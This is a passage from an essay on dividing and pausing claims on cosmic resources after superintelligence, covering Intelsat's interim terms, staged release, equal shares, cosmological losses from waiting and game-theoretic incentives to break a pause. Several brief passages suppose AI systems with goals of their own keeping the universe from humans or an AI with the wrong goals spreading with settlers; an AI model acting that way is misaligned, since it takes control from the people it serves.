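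His main example is Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States had the technology and money to build the network alone but wanted partners, partly to win a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union. In 1964 it signed interim agreements with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia. Votes depended on each member's expected use of the system, and the United States began with 60.1% of them. Its share could not fall below 50.5%, however many countries joined. Fourteen kinds of important decision also needed the support of members with another 12.5% of the votes, so the United States had to win over at least some Europeans.

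These terms favoured the Americans, who got them quickly by promising to negotiate again. Talks began in 1969, and the definitive agreements took effect in February 1973. They capped the American vote at 40%, took management away from the American company that had run the system, and created a procedure for setting up separate networks, which the interim rules had forbidden. The United States had expected to lose its dominant position, and it gave that position up on schedule and without a fight. This is encouraging for anyone who wants powerful states to honour temporary rules.

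However, the interim terms had no expiry date of the kind MacAskill recommends. They stayed in force for more than eight years, including a little over two years of negotiation and nearly two more before the new terms took effect. A deadlock would have left them in place. If a ban lapses after 20 years, a deadlock leaves no rules, so the crystal group would only have to block the renewal and have its probes ready when the ban lapsed, without winning an argument about space.

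Expiry therefore suits permissions better than prohibitions. A government might let a company mine an asteroid for 20 years, after which the right would return to the public unless legislators renewed it. The ban on permanent claims would continue until the countries bound by it agreed on a replacement, as the Intelsat terms did. This brings back some of Hanson's problem, since a ban that ends only by agreement can outlast its usefulness. A fixed duty to negotiate, like the one the Americans accepted in 1964, would at least make those countries reconsider the ban.

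It also helped Intelsat that its early leader could not keep its gains without other countries. Satellites need replacing, and a global network needs ground stations abroad. The owner of a well-defended star system would need nobody's cooperation, so an interim arrangement that gave out star systems on condition of later talks would be much weaker than one that gave out nothing.

### Releasing the resources in stages

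Staged release means allocating a fraction of the resources now and the rest at set later dates. The best-known version comes from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario that six authors published in July 2026. The project presents its "Plan A" as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the story, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a reckless race, and they delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) until 2040. An epilogue and a supplement on space governance discuss what happens to the galaxies.

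Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, says in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the team left this material out of the main text because they worried that policymakers in Washington would find it strange to read about the type of auction that decides who gets how many galaxies.

In the epilogue, each person receives a claim on part of the reachable universe and can sell it. The supplement suggests several variations. Under one, people would distribute 10% of the resources now, another 10% in a century, another 10% in a millennium, and so on. Under another, recipients would have to wait before selling, a restriction the supplement describes as somewhat paternalistic. A third would reserve 10% for people who behaved altruistically.

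The long reflection leaves open when humanity has thought enough. With staged release, nobody has to decide this, because each release happens on a fixed date even if the reflection is unfinished. Until then, the unreleased resources are a shared endowment, held in common for all beneficiaries with their final use undecided. If the first round goes badly, people can change the method before the second.

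The release dates need not be evenly spaced. If each date after the first century came ten times later than the one before, half the resources would be released after 100,000 years and the last tenth after ten billion. This schedule gives the earliest generations a share they can use and still leaves most of the decision to people who know more. It also assumes that someone will enforce the rules for the full ten billion years.

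Enforcement might not be so hard at first. When the second tenth was due for release after a century, no probe could have travelled more than 100 light years, so the first owners would hold only a tiny fraction of what they had received. After 100,000 years, they could occupy most of the Milky Way and command billions of times the Sun's power. An authority on Earth could hardly stop them from taking nearby galaxies that had not yet been released. The supplement suggests putting an enforcer on every interstellar probe. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) develops this idea. Its "nightwatchman" is an AI system that upholds a few universal rules wherever it lands, and the first launches might have to wait until people have chosen those rules carefully.

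Alexander writes that the two countries' agreement in Plan A would probably fall apart if they did nothing for fifty years, so the plan is to get what is needed from it within a decade or two. Around 2040, once people are sure that AI systems share their aims, those systems take charge of matters such as nuclear weapons and can refuse to let a leader misuse them. A release schedule that runs for millennia therefore depends on trustworthy AI systems rather than on a treaty. If the systems turned out to be untrustworthy, the later releases might never happen.

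The long schedule might be unnecessary if AI systems were trustworthy and good at philosophy. In the comments on *AI 2040 Plan A*, the group's Alignment Forum post, a reader asked why the negotiators in the story don't have their AI advisers solve moral philosophy before dividing the universe. One of the scenario's authors agreed that handing such problems to AI is basically the right approach, but conceded that making AI systems good enough at philosophy may be very difficult and might not happen by default. On this view, the later releases are a safeguard in case the first answer turns out to be wrong despite seeming wise.

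### What equal shares would do to simple goals

Giving everyone a claim changes the opening contest between the crystal group and the undecided group. Launching early no longer gains the crystal group anything, because it owns only its members' shares and has to leave the others alone. Even if it turns those shares into crystals on the first day, the undecided group can leave its own shares untouched for a thousand years without losing any of them.

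One commenter under *AI 2040 Plan A* doubted that anyone should hand large parts of the universe to religious fundamentalists and other fanatics. Another answered that the scenario has rules against slavery and torture, and that agreements to live and let live have worked better than wars over religion. This second commenter also expected dogmatic settlers to change their beliefs within a few thousand years anyway. A third was less sure, arguing that some believers will tell their AI systems to keep them faithful once the systems can do so, and that others may follow suit to prove their loyalty. Someone then suggested a global rule against permanent commitments by people who don't understand what they are giving up.

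Equal shares limit how far an easily specified goal can spread, but they do not stop people from choosing one. If a believer commits a share forever at age twenty, that share is as locked in as a galaxy the crystal group seized, though much smaller.

### Whether people should be able to sell

The limit holds only if the crystal group cannot buy other people's shares. One reader of the scenario guessed, without much confidence, that the market price of an average galaxy would be between $250 and $25,000 invested in the stock market today. The estimate is based on about 20 billion galaxies, each with as much matter as the Milky Way. If together they were worth as much as everything people now own, roughly $500 trillion, each would cost $25,000. The lower figure is 1% of that. The reader thought that if a galaxy sold for less, whoever was in power a thousand years later would call the sale unfair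 and reverse it.

A person with $100 billion could buy four million galaxies at $25,000 each. Ownership of galaxies would then reflect who happened to be rich when superintelligence arrived. The price depends heavily on how many galaxies there are to sell, though. Ord's figures for starlight imply only about a billion Milky Ways, which would raise the upper price to $500,000.

A commenter on the Alignment Forum doubted that many such sales would happen. If everyone receives about a ten-billionth of the reachable universe, there may not be enough money on Earth to persuade more than a small minority to sell, even if most owners care only a little. But a minority of sellers could still give the crystal group an advantage, and people in urgent need of money would sell first.

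In July 2026 a critic of the epilogue argued on the forum LessWrong that this outcome would be unacceptable even if everyone ended up rich by present standards. A person soon has enough mansions, the critic reasoned, but energy can also run a mind, and a thousand galaxies would run one for about a thousand times as long as a single galaxy. Unequal holdings would therefore mean that some people died a thousand times sooner than others. The critic also feared that people who expected to keep forever whatever they held on a certain date would take reckless risks to hold more by then, and would fight any safety measure that slowed them down. The supplement similarly warns that if bargaining power will decide the shares, people will spend the crucial years competing for position. The critic did not expect the reserve for altruists to help much, since people would find ways to look altruistic.

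The critic's first remedy is to make the shares inalienable, so that owners could not sell them, pledge them for a loan or lease them out for a thousand years. Many legal systems ban the sale of organs, and Americans cannot sign away their Social Security benefits. The critic cites Russia's voucher privatisation of the 1990s as a warning about letting people freely sell the shares they are given.

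Inalienable shares block trades that would leave both sides better off. Someone who cares only about the next eighty years, for example, might much rather have a house than a galaxy. Tradable claims could also spread income more widely. If human work loses most of its value because of AI, income will go mainly to owners of capital, and gradually distributing tradable rights in space could make everyone an owner without confiscating anything.

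A ban on sales would also be hard to write. If the crystal group couldn't buy a neighbour's galaxy, it could pay the neighbour to fill it with crystals. The neighbour would still own the galaxy, but the crystal group would have what it wanted. To prevent this, the law would have to restrict contracts about how people use their shares, including many ordinary agreements that settlers would need. A long waiting period before any sale or contract might provide much of the same protection without restricting owners permanently, and it would give them time to learn what they had and what they wanted.

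### Allocation by distance, and people who copy themselves

The critic's second remedy is to allocate resources in stages, by distance from Earth. Everything within 1,000 light years would be allocated now, perhaps in a way that reflected existing wealth if that were politically necessary. A later competition or civic process would assign the next 1,000 light years, and another would assign the 1,000 after that.

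This proposal first releases a far smaller share than the AI 2040 schedule does. The Milky Way alone is about 100,000 light years across, and a sphere with a radius of ten billion light years has 10<sup>21</sup> times the volume of the first zone. A crystal group that captured the whole first zone would hold almost none of the total, but everyone else would have to cross that zone to reach the rest. The ten-billion-light-year radius spans ten million zones, so even with one contest a year, the last would take place ten million years from now.

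Keeping the contests fair gets harder with each round, because winners can use their winnings to prepare for the next one. The critic suggested adjusting for people who had used earlier winnings to improve their own minds, and thought designers could solve such problems between rounds. Owners of the first zone can outbid everyone else if the rounds are auctions, and can afford the most intelligent contestants if the rounds are tests of merit.

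Giving equal shares to individuals would avoid that bias but favor groups that grow quickly. A commenter objected that people would copy themselves, or raise large numbers of descendants who shared their goals. If two groups start with a thousand people each, and one doubles every year for ten years before the next release while the other stays the same size, the growing group will have 1,024,000 members and collect 99.9% of the shares. The crystal group would find this easy because it already knows which goals it wants its copies to have.

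The critic replied that the law could treat all copies of a person as one owner, and that forcing one's goals on children who are not copies would violate their rights. The first rule works for exact copies, but a group could make each new member slightly different, and then a court would have to decide how different a member must be to count as a separate owner. Enforcing the second would require officials to tell indoctrination from upbringing, which they already struggle to do.

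Governments could more simply list everyone alive on a certain date and give shares in every later release only to those people or their heirs. Nobody would then gain by copying people. But people born later could get shares only through inheritance, even though resources were held back partly to let later generations decide. Governments using staged release must either count new people, which rewards copying, or ignore them, which gives the present population a permanent claim.

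### Whether ownership would survive at all

*On Owning Galaxies* rejects an assumption behind all these allocation schemes, that owning a galaxy would still mean something after superintelligence. The essay criticises people who picture the future as a much larger version of today's economy, in which shareholders become "galactic landlords", and argues that the change ahead will sweep away every existing structure. In the discussion, its author asked readers to imagine that they were a superintelligence and could either keep the universe or give it to the less intelligent species that built them.

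A defender of the property scenario agreed that nobody would get anything if AI systems pursued goals of their own. But if the systems did what their makers intended, they would probably obey the law and serve their users, as developers try to make them do now. Money could survive because governments and company boards would include many wealthy people who don't want to abolish wealth, and events might move too fast for anyone else to organise a revolution.

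Critics of this view made two main arguments. They argued first that major changes in technology often bring a new elite to power, as when industrial capitalists displaced the landed aristocracy, and that the people who direct the AI systems would have little need to honour anyone else's shares. They also argued that even secure property rights can destroy themselves, since the richest owners can pay for laws that make them richer. Neither argument shows that ownership would collapse, but both suggest that a legal claim protects its holder only while someone more powerful is willing to enforce it.

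This doubt weakens some designs more than others. Equal shares and staged release would be pointless if titles became worthless. A ban on launches doesn't require a theory of who owns what, and it would protect the undecided group even in a world without property. But it needs an enforcer, and the upheaval that made titles worthless could also remove the enforcer.

The table compares the designs on the four questions and on how well each would keep an easily specified goal from taking an early lead, assuming someone enforces the rules.

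| Design | What it forbids | How long it lasts | Who can end it | Resources meanwhile | Effect on an early lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long reflection | Irreversible steps, including settling the stars | Centuries to a million years | Nobody named | Stars unclaimed; use of the solar system unclear | Strong among the stars, weaker if one party can outgrow the rest at home |
| Limits inside the solar system | Large or unapproved claims, possibly after a trigger | Until expiry or a new agreement | Legislatures or treaty members | Some use under licence | Strong if the trigger comes early enough |
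| Extrasolar clause | Travel or claims beyond the solar system | Until states agree otherwise | States, by a majority still to be defined | Stars unclaimed; the Sun's energy open to all | Strong among the stars, none at home |
| Staged release | Claims on unreleased resources | Set dates, up to millennia or longer | The calendar | A shared endowment | Limits the first grab to 10%; later rounds depend on the method |
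| Equal shares that owners can sell | Taking other people's shares | Permanent | Each owner, by selling | Each owner decides | Removes the reward for launching first, but lets the rich buy more |
| Equal shares that owners cannot sell | Taking, buying or leasing other people's shares | Permanent | Nobody named | Each owner decides | Strong, unless groups copy themselves or pay others to use shares their way |
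| Allocation by distance | Claims beyond the current zone | One round per 1,000 light years | Whoever runs each round | A shared endowment | Keeps the first grab tiny, but early winners may dominate later rounds |

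## What cosmology says waiting costs

Several of these designs would leave the distant galaxies unclaimed for centuries, and some for far longer. Meanwhile, the space between galaxies is expanding at an accelerating rate, and every year a few more galaxies get so far away that even light sent from Earth could never reach them. Stars are also burning fuel that nobody uses. Waiting therefore reduces the resources available later, even if everyone keeps to the agreement, and astronomers know enough to estimate by how much.

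### How fast the galaxies go

Light leaving Earth today can reach galaxies that are now up to 16.5 billion light years away. Ord calls this region the affectable universe and estimates that it contains about 20 billion galaxies. Telescopes can detect galaxies much further away. According to the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025), most galaxies in pictures such as the Hubble Deep Field, a long exposure of one small patch of sky, have already crossed the boundary. We still receive light they emitted long ago, but nothing that leaves Earth now will ever reach them.

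On a map of where galaxies are today, the boundary moves inwards about one light year per year. The volume of a sphere is proportional to the cube of its radius, so the share lost each year is about three times 1/16.5 billion, or one part in 5.5 billion. Ord's rounded figure is one part in 5 billion, which is about three galaxies a year. The table applies his estimates for longer delays to the 20 billion galaxies.

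| Delay before setting out | Galaxies still in reach | Share lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million years | 19.996 billion | 0.02% |
| 10 million years | 19.96 billion | 0.2% |
| 100 million years | 19.6 billion | 2% |
| 1 billion years | 16 billion | 20% |
| 10 billion years | 4 billion | 80% |
| 150 billion years | 55 | Nearly all |

The last 55 galaxies are the Milky Way and its neighbours, which gravity holds together. The percentages are nearly the same for any travel speed above about 2% of the speed of light.

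The wasted starlight probably matters even less. Stars radiate less than 0.1% of their mass as light over their lifetimes. By Ord's figures, matter falling into a black hole gives off 5.7% of its mass as light, so a civilisation that could use this or a similar method would lose little by wasting starlight. Some uses of energy might also become more efficient with time. Erasing one bit of computer memory takes less energy at lower temperatures, and in 500 billion years the background temperature of space will be about a trillionth of today's. Other researchers have disputed how much anyone would gain, and Ord doubts that hardware could work in such cold. If hardware could, that would be a reason to collect matter early and save it for later use.

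All these figures depend on the assumption that dark energy, the unknown cause of the accelerating expansion, keeps a constant density. Measurements agree with that to within about 10%, but the question is still open. If dark energy weakened enough, there would be no limit to the number of galaxies people could reach, and less would be lost by waiting. If it grew stronger, the expansion could eventually tear galaxies apart, and civilisation would have much less time.

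### Astronomical waste

The loss looks very different in absolute terms. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimated how many people could live around the stars of the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes ours. The supercluster has about 10<sup>13</sup> stars. Bostrom assumed that machines around each star could perform 10<sup>42</sup> operations per second and that simulating a human brain takes 10<sup>17</sup>, which gives 10<sup>25</sup> minds per star and 10<sup>38</sup> in the supercluster. If each life lasts a century, every second of delay means about 10<sup>29</sup> fewer lives. Bostrom also calculated the loss without simulated minds, assuming that each star supports ten billion ordinary people, and found that a second's delay still means more than ten trillion fewer lives.

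Bostrom nonetheless concluded that reducing the risk of catastrophe matters more than launching sooner. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people could realistically cause or prevent lasts years or decades. A catastrophe that ended civilisation would lose everything, so reducing the chance of one by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

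Christiano has estimated that each year of delay loses roughly a billionth of the future's value. He had earlier argued, as summarised in the EA Forum's *Astronomical waste* entry, that because the universe has existed for about ten billion years, it would be surprising if natural processes were now destroying much more than a ten-billionth of its usefulness each year. Ord's figure for galaxies lies between these two. The rest of this section uses one billionth, the figure least favourable to waiting.

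These fractions rest on the assumption that a good life is equally valuable whenever it happens. At a discount rate of 1% a year, anything delayed by a thousand years would be worth about 1/21,000 as much. Bostrom notes that utilitarians usually reject such discounting for moral questions. Discounting at that rate would also make distant galaxies almost worthless from the start, since nobody can reach them for millions of years.

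### The danger during the wait

At a billionth a year, a thousand-year pause loses a millionth of the future's value. Suppose each year of the pause also has a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe that permanently ruins humanity's prospects. The chance of avoiding one for all thousand years is 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, or about 37%. The expected loss is then about 63%, more than 600,000 times the loss from delaying expansion.

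| Length of wait | Lost to expansion and burning stars | Lost if the yearly risk is 0.1% | Lost if the yearly risk is 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 0.00001% | 10% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 years | 0.0001% | 63% | 1% |
| 10,000 years | 0.001% | Over 99.99% | 10% |
| 1 million years | 0.1% | Virtually everything | Over 99.99% |

The yearly risks are only illustrations, but the danger of catastrophe outweighs the loss of galaxies until the yearly risk falls to about one in a billion. MacAskill's ten thousand years of reflection would lose only a tiny share of the reachable galaxies, but would almost certainly be fatal at a yearly risk of 0.1%. This strongly supports the order of stages in *The Precipice*, where humanity makes itself safe before it starts to reflect.

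The table attributes all of the danger to the pause, but launching would remove only part of it. Ord points out that a civilisation with settlements around many stars is harder to destroy. A ban on leaving the solar system would give up that protection, which may well be the largest physical loss from the ban. But Ord also expects wars and ideologies to spread between settlements for as long as the settlements can reach one another. An AI system with the wrong goals could also follow the settlers or leave with them.

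A pause could also make the future safer or better. An improvement of one part in a million, in the odds of survival or in what people eventually build, would make up for the galaxies lost over a thousand-year pause.

Faster probes would make up for the losses from waiting even more easily. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, calculated how many bright galaxies a probe launched from here could reach at various speeds. The number is 116 million at half the speed of light, 762 million at 80%, and about 4.1 billion at 99%. Going from 80% to 99% multiplies the number by more than five. By Ord's table, a civilisation would have to wait roughly ten billion years before cosmic expansion cancelled that gain.

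### What a head start is worth

Those sums estimate the loss to humanity as a whole. A single claimant, such as the crystal group, also cares about arriving before its rivals, and leaving early doesn't guarantee that.

Kennedy (2006), in *Interstellar Travel*, called the problem the "incentive trap". Travellers may put off leaving because they expect a later, faster ship to overtake them, and if everyone reasons this way, nobody goes. Kennedy's "wait calculation" finds the best date to leave. If probes get 1% faster every year, waiting one more year shortens the trip by about 1%. On a 500-year trip, a year's wait saves about five years, so it is better to wait. Once the trip is down to 100 years, another year's wait saves only about one, and anyone who leaves later will arrive later.

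Kennedy calculated when to leave for Barnard's Star, six light years away. Futility Closet's *The Incentive Trap* (2020) quotes the result: if growth continues at 1.4% a year, the best time to leave is about 635 years from now, and the trip then takes 145 years. Kennedy thought a sudden leap in travel technology was unlikely and that waiting for one would be irrational. That judgement looks weaker if AI can fit a century of research into a decade, as Forethought expects.

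Near the speed of light there is much less room for improvement. If one probe leaves *h* years before a faster one, the second catches up at a distance of

d = h / (1/v<sub>1</sub> − 1/v<sub>2</sub>)

light years, where v<sub>1</sub> and v<sub>2</sub> are the two speeds as fractions of the speed of light. The table gives the first probe a ten-year lead.

| Speed of the first probe | Speed of the second | Where the second catches up |
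|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 10 light years |
| 0.8 | 0.99 | 42 light years |
| 0.99 | 0.999 | 1,100 light years |
| 0.999 | 0.9999 | 11,100 light years |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | Never |

In the third row, the early claimant gets the stars within 1,100 light years. That is a small part of the Milky Way, so the latecomer can still be first to most of the galaxy and to every other galaxy. The crystal group therefore gains fairly little by rushing while probes are still improving, unless its settlements can use later designs. They might be able to, because a radio message with plans for the faster probe would travel slightly faster than the probe itself. A settlement 100 light years out would receive the plans about five weeks before the rival flew past, and would have to build and launch its own copy in that time to keep the lead.

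Once technology stops improving, the risk of being overtaken by a faster design no longer discourages anyone from leaving early. Two claimants with the best possible probes travel at the same speed, so the one that leaves ten years earlier arrives everywhere ten years earlier. If the first to arrive can keep what it finds, those ten years could decide who owns nearly everything, even though humanity as a whole would lose only a hundred-millionth of the value by waiting ten years.

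A short head start should be decisive among nearby stars but much less reliable between galaxies. On a journey of a million light years, a rival could make up ten years by averaging 0.001% faster, perhaps because it had better luck with repairs or braking. A head start of a thousand years would be harder to lose, so if one claimant secretly ignored a pause, a long pause would do much more damage than a short one.

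### How cheap launching could be

Armstrong and Sandberg wanted to know why nobody has seen aliens, and argued in part that any civilisation that could settle other stars could easily settle other galaxies. They started with a 30-gram replicator, the part of a probe that copies itself on arrival. They thought 30 grams was reasonable for a machine with an AI system and small manipulator arms, because the smallest acorns weigh only about a gram.

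The replicator needs a rocket to slow down at its target. The launch mass is about 5 kilograms with an antimatter rocket braking from 99% of the speed of light, 15 tonnes with a fusion rocket braking from 80%, and 35 tonnes with a fission rocket braking from 50%. Dust could destroy a fast probe, so the plan calls for 40 probes per galaxy if they use antimatter and two if they use the slower fusion or fission rockets. Each probe flies straight to its target without stopping to refuel or build more probes.

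For power, they proposed taking Mercury apart and turning it into a swarm of mirrors and collectors around the Sun. Work would start with one square kilometre of solar panels on the planet's surface. Each new batch of collectors would supply energy to mine material for the next. Even if each batch took five years to process, the planet would be gone in 31 years, most of it in the last four. The finished swarm could launch probes to every reachable galaxy in about half an hour with fission rockets, a little over two hours with antimatter and six hours with fusion.

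These times depend heavily on the assumed replicator mass of 30 grams. Armstrong and Sandberg also calculated them for a 500-tonne replicator, based on a cautious design from 1980, and found that the launches would take between 900 and 11,400 years of the swarm's output. That is still brief by cosmic standards, but too long for any group to do it on impulse. The antimatter version also needs more antimatter than anyone knows how to make or store.

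If the small design works, a claimant could start without dismantling Mercury. Launching one 5-kilogram antimatter probe would take about as much energy as humanity now uses in six days, counting its fuel and a launcher that wastes half the energy. Launching a full set of 40 would take about eight months' worth. The replicator that survived could build its own swarm in the new galaxy and send probes to nearly every star there. Such low energy requirements would tempt people to break a pause, and small launches might be harder to detect than the dismantling of a planet.

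### Who bears the cost

People alive now might object that they are the ones who have to wait, even if the loss is only a millionth of the future's value and may seem trivial to someone who counts all possible future people equally. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) makes a version of this objection to delays in AI. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that shared human aims might cure ageing and most diseases. Bostrom supposes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 with it. Launching superintelligence immediately would then raise life expectancy unless the chance that it killed everyone was above 97%, since 3% of 1,400 years is about 40. When Bostrom assumes that AI gets safer over time, the best delay is usually less than ten years.

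Haggstrom's *Full speed ahead* calls this kind of argument for speeding up AI abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom's paper deliberately leaves out future generations, whose interests were the whole basis of the 2003 argument. But even someone who fully accepts the paper's argument has little reason to oppose a pause on claims to distant resources, because medical care doesn't depend on other galaxies and Forethought's extrasolar clause would leave the solar system open to use. The argument does count against a long reflection that also postponed advanced AI, and against a ban on using the Sun's energy if new medicine needed that energy.

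The solar system could supply a growing economy for a long time. *How much of the Solar System should we leave as Wilderness?* (2019) proposes an alarm for when people are close to using an eighth of the solar system's resources, because only three more doublings in use would then exhaust them. According to the paper, that point is probably a long way off at 3.5% growth a year. Humanity's power use would have to double about 45 times to match the Sun's whole output, which would take some 900 years at that rate.

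If self-copying machines doubled the economy every year, those 45 doublings would take 45 years, so a ban on going further would start to limit people alive today. By then the Sun's output, shared equally among eight billion people, would give each of them about 4,000 times as much power as all of humanity uses now. Someone who expected to live 1,400 years might still want to settle a nearby star, and the ban would prevent that. Someone who stayed on Earth and wanted a galaxy a million light years away would lose much less, because a round trip would take at least two million years.

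## When a claimant gains by breaking the pause

If one government ruled the whole Earth, it could leave the galaxies alone for a thousand years and lose almost nothing, provided it avoided catastrophe in the meantime. Economists worked out in the 1970s what such a government would gain by waiting, but they assumed that nobody else could take the resources first. If there are rivals, much of the gain can disappear, and whether a pause lasts depends on what each claimant expects to get by breaking it.

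### The value of keeping a choice open

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, concluded that uncertainty about a project's environmental costs lowers its net benefit in certain important cases, and that an efficient government policy will generally restrict such projects. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. Planners often replace an uncertain future benefit with its average, and Henry proved that this leads them to make irreversible decisions too often, even if they are not averse to risk.

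Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, who admits to having used the same shortcut, restates the argument with a tract of land and two periods. The owner can develop the land now or leave it wild. Development is permanent, but an owner who leaves the land wild can still develop it in the second period, after learning what each use is worth. The gain from deciding later is the option value:

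Option value = E[max(D, P)] − max(E[D], E[P])

Here D and P are the second-period benefits of developing and preserving, and E is the average over all the possible outcomes. The first term is the owner's expected benefit from choosing after learning which use is better, and the second is the expected benefit from choosing now, based only on averages. The first can't be smaller than the second, because the owner can always ignore the new information.

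Suppose a government could fill a star system with a new kind of digital mind. These minds are equally likely to be happy, which would be worth 100 units, or to suffer, which would be worth −60. An empty system is worth 0. If the government had to choose now, it would fill the system, since the average is 20. If it waited until it understood such minds, it would fill the system only in the good case, and could expect 50. The option value of waiting is therefore 30, even for a government that doesn't mind risk.

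Waiting has this value only if people learn something. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, treats the chance to gather new information as a third requirement alongside uncertainty and irreversibility. If a thousand years of debate left the odds about digital minds at 50:50, the government would have gained nothing by waiting.

The landowner can also safely wait because the law keeps the neighbours from building on the tract, but nobody has that protection for a galaxy.

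### How rivals erode it

Weeds (2000), in *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition*, describes two firms that can each invest, and the first to invest gets the whole asset, so each wants to move just before the other. If the firms are identical, delay has no value, and they invest as soon as the investment is barely profitable.

Suppose a star system is worth 100 units. Launching a probe to it costs 120 units today, and the cost falls by 10 a year until it reaches 20 in year ten. A claimant with no rival would wait ten years and gain 80. But if a rival plans to launch in year ten, launching in year nine wins the system and gains 70. The rival then does better by launching in year eight and gaining 60, and so on back to year three, when a launch gains only 10. A launch in year two would gain nothing, so the undercutting stops. Competition has destroyed 70 of the 80 units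 that waiting would have gained, although neither claimant made a mistake.

Economists call this preemption. In *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, Fudenberg and Tirole (1985) showed that with two firms, the threat of preemption leaves the first mover no better off than the second, because the first has to move so early that the cost of doing so cancels its advantage. This result does not hold in general for larger groups. In *Option Exercise Games*, Grenadier (2002) found that competition "drastically erodes the value of the option to wait" and pushes firms to invest at close to break-even.

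Rivalry doesn't always have this effect. Fudenberg and Tirole found that if the gain from moving first is small enough, both firms can adopt late and neither has a reason to change its plan. Weeds found something similar in a patent race. The firm that starts research first may not have made the discovery when its rival joins, and from then on the two are equally likely to win. Each firm may hold back because its own investment would set off the race, so the two can wait longer than a single firm would. Weeds compares them to distance runners who stay in a pack until someone breaks away near the end.

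Claimants keep to the pause because rivals can overtake anyone who launches early. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, found that under some conditions an arbitrarily small head start is enough to shut out rivals, depending on whether a firm that is behind can leapfrog the leader. In space, latecomers can leapfrog only while probes keep getting faster. A pause should therefore be easiest to keep while probe designs are immature and hardest once claimants have good probes to launch.

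### Burning the commons

A race also changes which competitors remain. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) models a wave of colonisation that has been spreading for many generations. Probes ("seeds") land at stars ("oases"), and each colony grows for a while, then launches more seeds. Nobody can enforce property rights in an empty oasis, so the first seed to land gets it.

Suppose two seeds from each colony survive on average, so the number of colonies at the front of the wave doubles every generation. A colony could then launch faster seeds, or launch sooner, and accept that only one would survive. Its descendants would pull ahead and reach the empty stars first. Colonies can do this whenever more than one seed per colony survives, so the front settles down only when exactly one does. A colony that can build a million seeds then loses 999,999 of them on the way and uses everything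 it produced to keep its place.

If the danger is the same along the whole route, making a seed twice as penetrating raises a one-in-a-trillion chance of survival to one in a million. Colonists at the front would therefore spend up to a million times as many resources on each such seed.

Over time this rewards colonists who care about staying in front and removes those who spend on anything else. A colony that put a tenth of its output into schools would launch fewer seeds and fall behind. The Eudaimonians, who plan to race first and build happy lives later, can keep up only while they postpone the happy lives. Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling but mostly spares the slow-burning trunks. So the race need not consume everything, and a slower wave of settlers with different values could use what the first left behind, though Hanson hardly explored that possibility.

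Selection needs many generations to work. *Space races*, a paper on settling the universe quickly, points out that Hanson's colonists travel in short hops, while a civilisation that sends probes directly to distant galaxies has few generations for values to change. Hanson later wrote, in a 2008 essay on the space frontier, that the mix of personalities among our descendants depends on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era. Forethought adds that nobody knows whether a civilisation could quickly harvest most of a star's energy to speed up its probes; if it couldn't, it would have less energy to use for this.

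Hanson's racers also have a reason to stay home at first. In his model, a colony launches its seeds only after its growth has begun to slow, because until then it gains more by growing. He suggests that descendants who followed such strategies would not leave the solar system until economic growth had stopped accelerating. A claimant trying to win the galaxy might therefore spend years building industry around the Sun, which it could do even under a ban on leaving the solar system.

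### The condition for holding back

Consider a claimant that decides once whether to keep an agreed pause. It expects a share *s* of the resources if everyone waits. If it breaks the pause and gets away with it, it wins a larger share *w*. If the others stop it, it keeps only *f*. The chance that they stop it is *q*. Holding back pays if

s ≥ (1 − q)w + qf

The right-hand side is the average share that a breach would bring. Solving for *q* gives the lowest chance of being stopped that makes the pause worth keeping:

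q ≥ (w − s) / (w − f)

Suppose two equal claimants would each get half the resources after the pause. A successful breach would win 95%, and a failed one would leave the offender with 10%. To remove the expected gain from a breach, *q*, the chance that it fails, must be at least 0.45/0.85, or 53%. If ten equal claimants would each get a tenth, a successful breach still wins 95%, and a failed one leaves nothing, *q* must be at least about 89.5%. Adding members to an agreement increases the number who could break it and gives each a stronger reason to, because each member's share after the pause is smaller.

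The required chance of being stopped falls quickly when a successful breach brings the claimant less. If it brought 60% instead of 95%, the two-claimant case would require only a 20% chance.

Deterrence depends on what the claimant believes *q* to be, so even excellent inspectors won't deter a claimant who thinks they are incompetent. Catching a claimant breaking the pause counts towards *q* only if the others can then stop it.

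### Who is most tempted

In these figures, a 95% share is 1.9 times as good as a 50% share. That is right for the crystal group, since twice the matter makes twice as many crystals, but most people's private wishes don't scale this way. Someone who already owns a thousand galaxies would be unlikely to accept a coin flip between losing them all and getting a thousand more.

A simple way to represent this is to let value rise with the square root of the share. A 95% share is then worth 0.97, a 50% share 0.71 and a 10% share 0.32. With two claimants, a 41% chance of being stopped is enough to remove the expected gain from breaking the pause. The table lists the required chance for other kinds of goal.

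| How value depends on the share | Two claimants, 10% left after failure | Ten claimants, nothing left after failure |
|---|---|---|
| Anything above 1% is enough | None | None |
| Square root of the share | 41% | 68% |
| Proportional to the share | 53% | 89.5% |
| Square of the share | 73% | 99% |

The last row might describe a sect that hates the existence of rival faiths and so values the final few per cent most. The third row covers many easily specified goals, because when a goal is to maximise a count, the thousandth unit usually matters as much as the first. The claimants ready to launch first are therefore often the hardest to hold back.

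Easily specified goals and the temptation to break the pause don't always go together. An exact replica of Venice is an easily specified goal, but one planet would satisfy it. A utilitarian who counts every future life equally values each extra galaxy as much as the last, and so may be as tempted as the crystal group even after decades of thinking about ethics.

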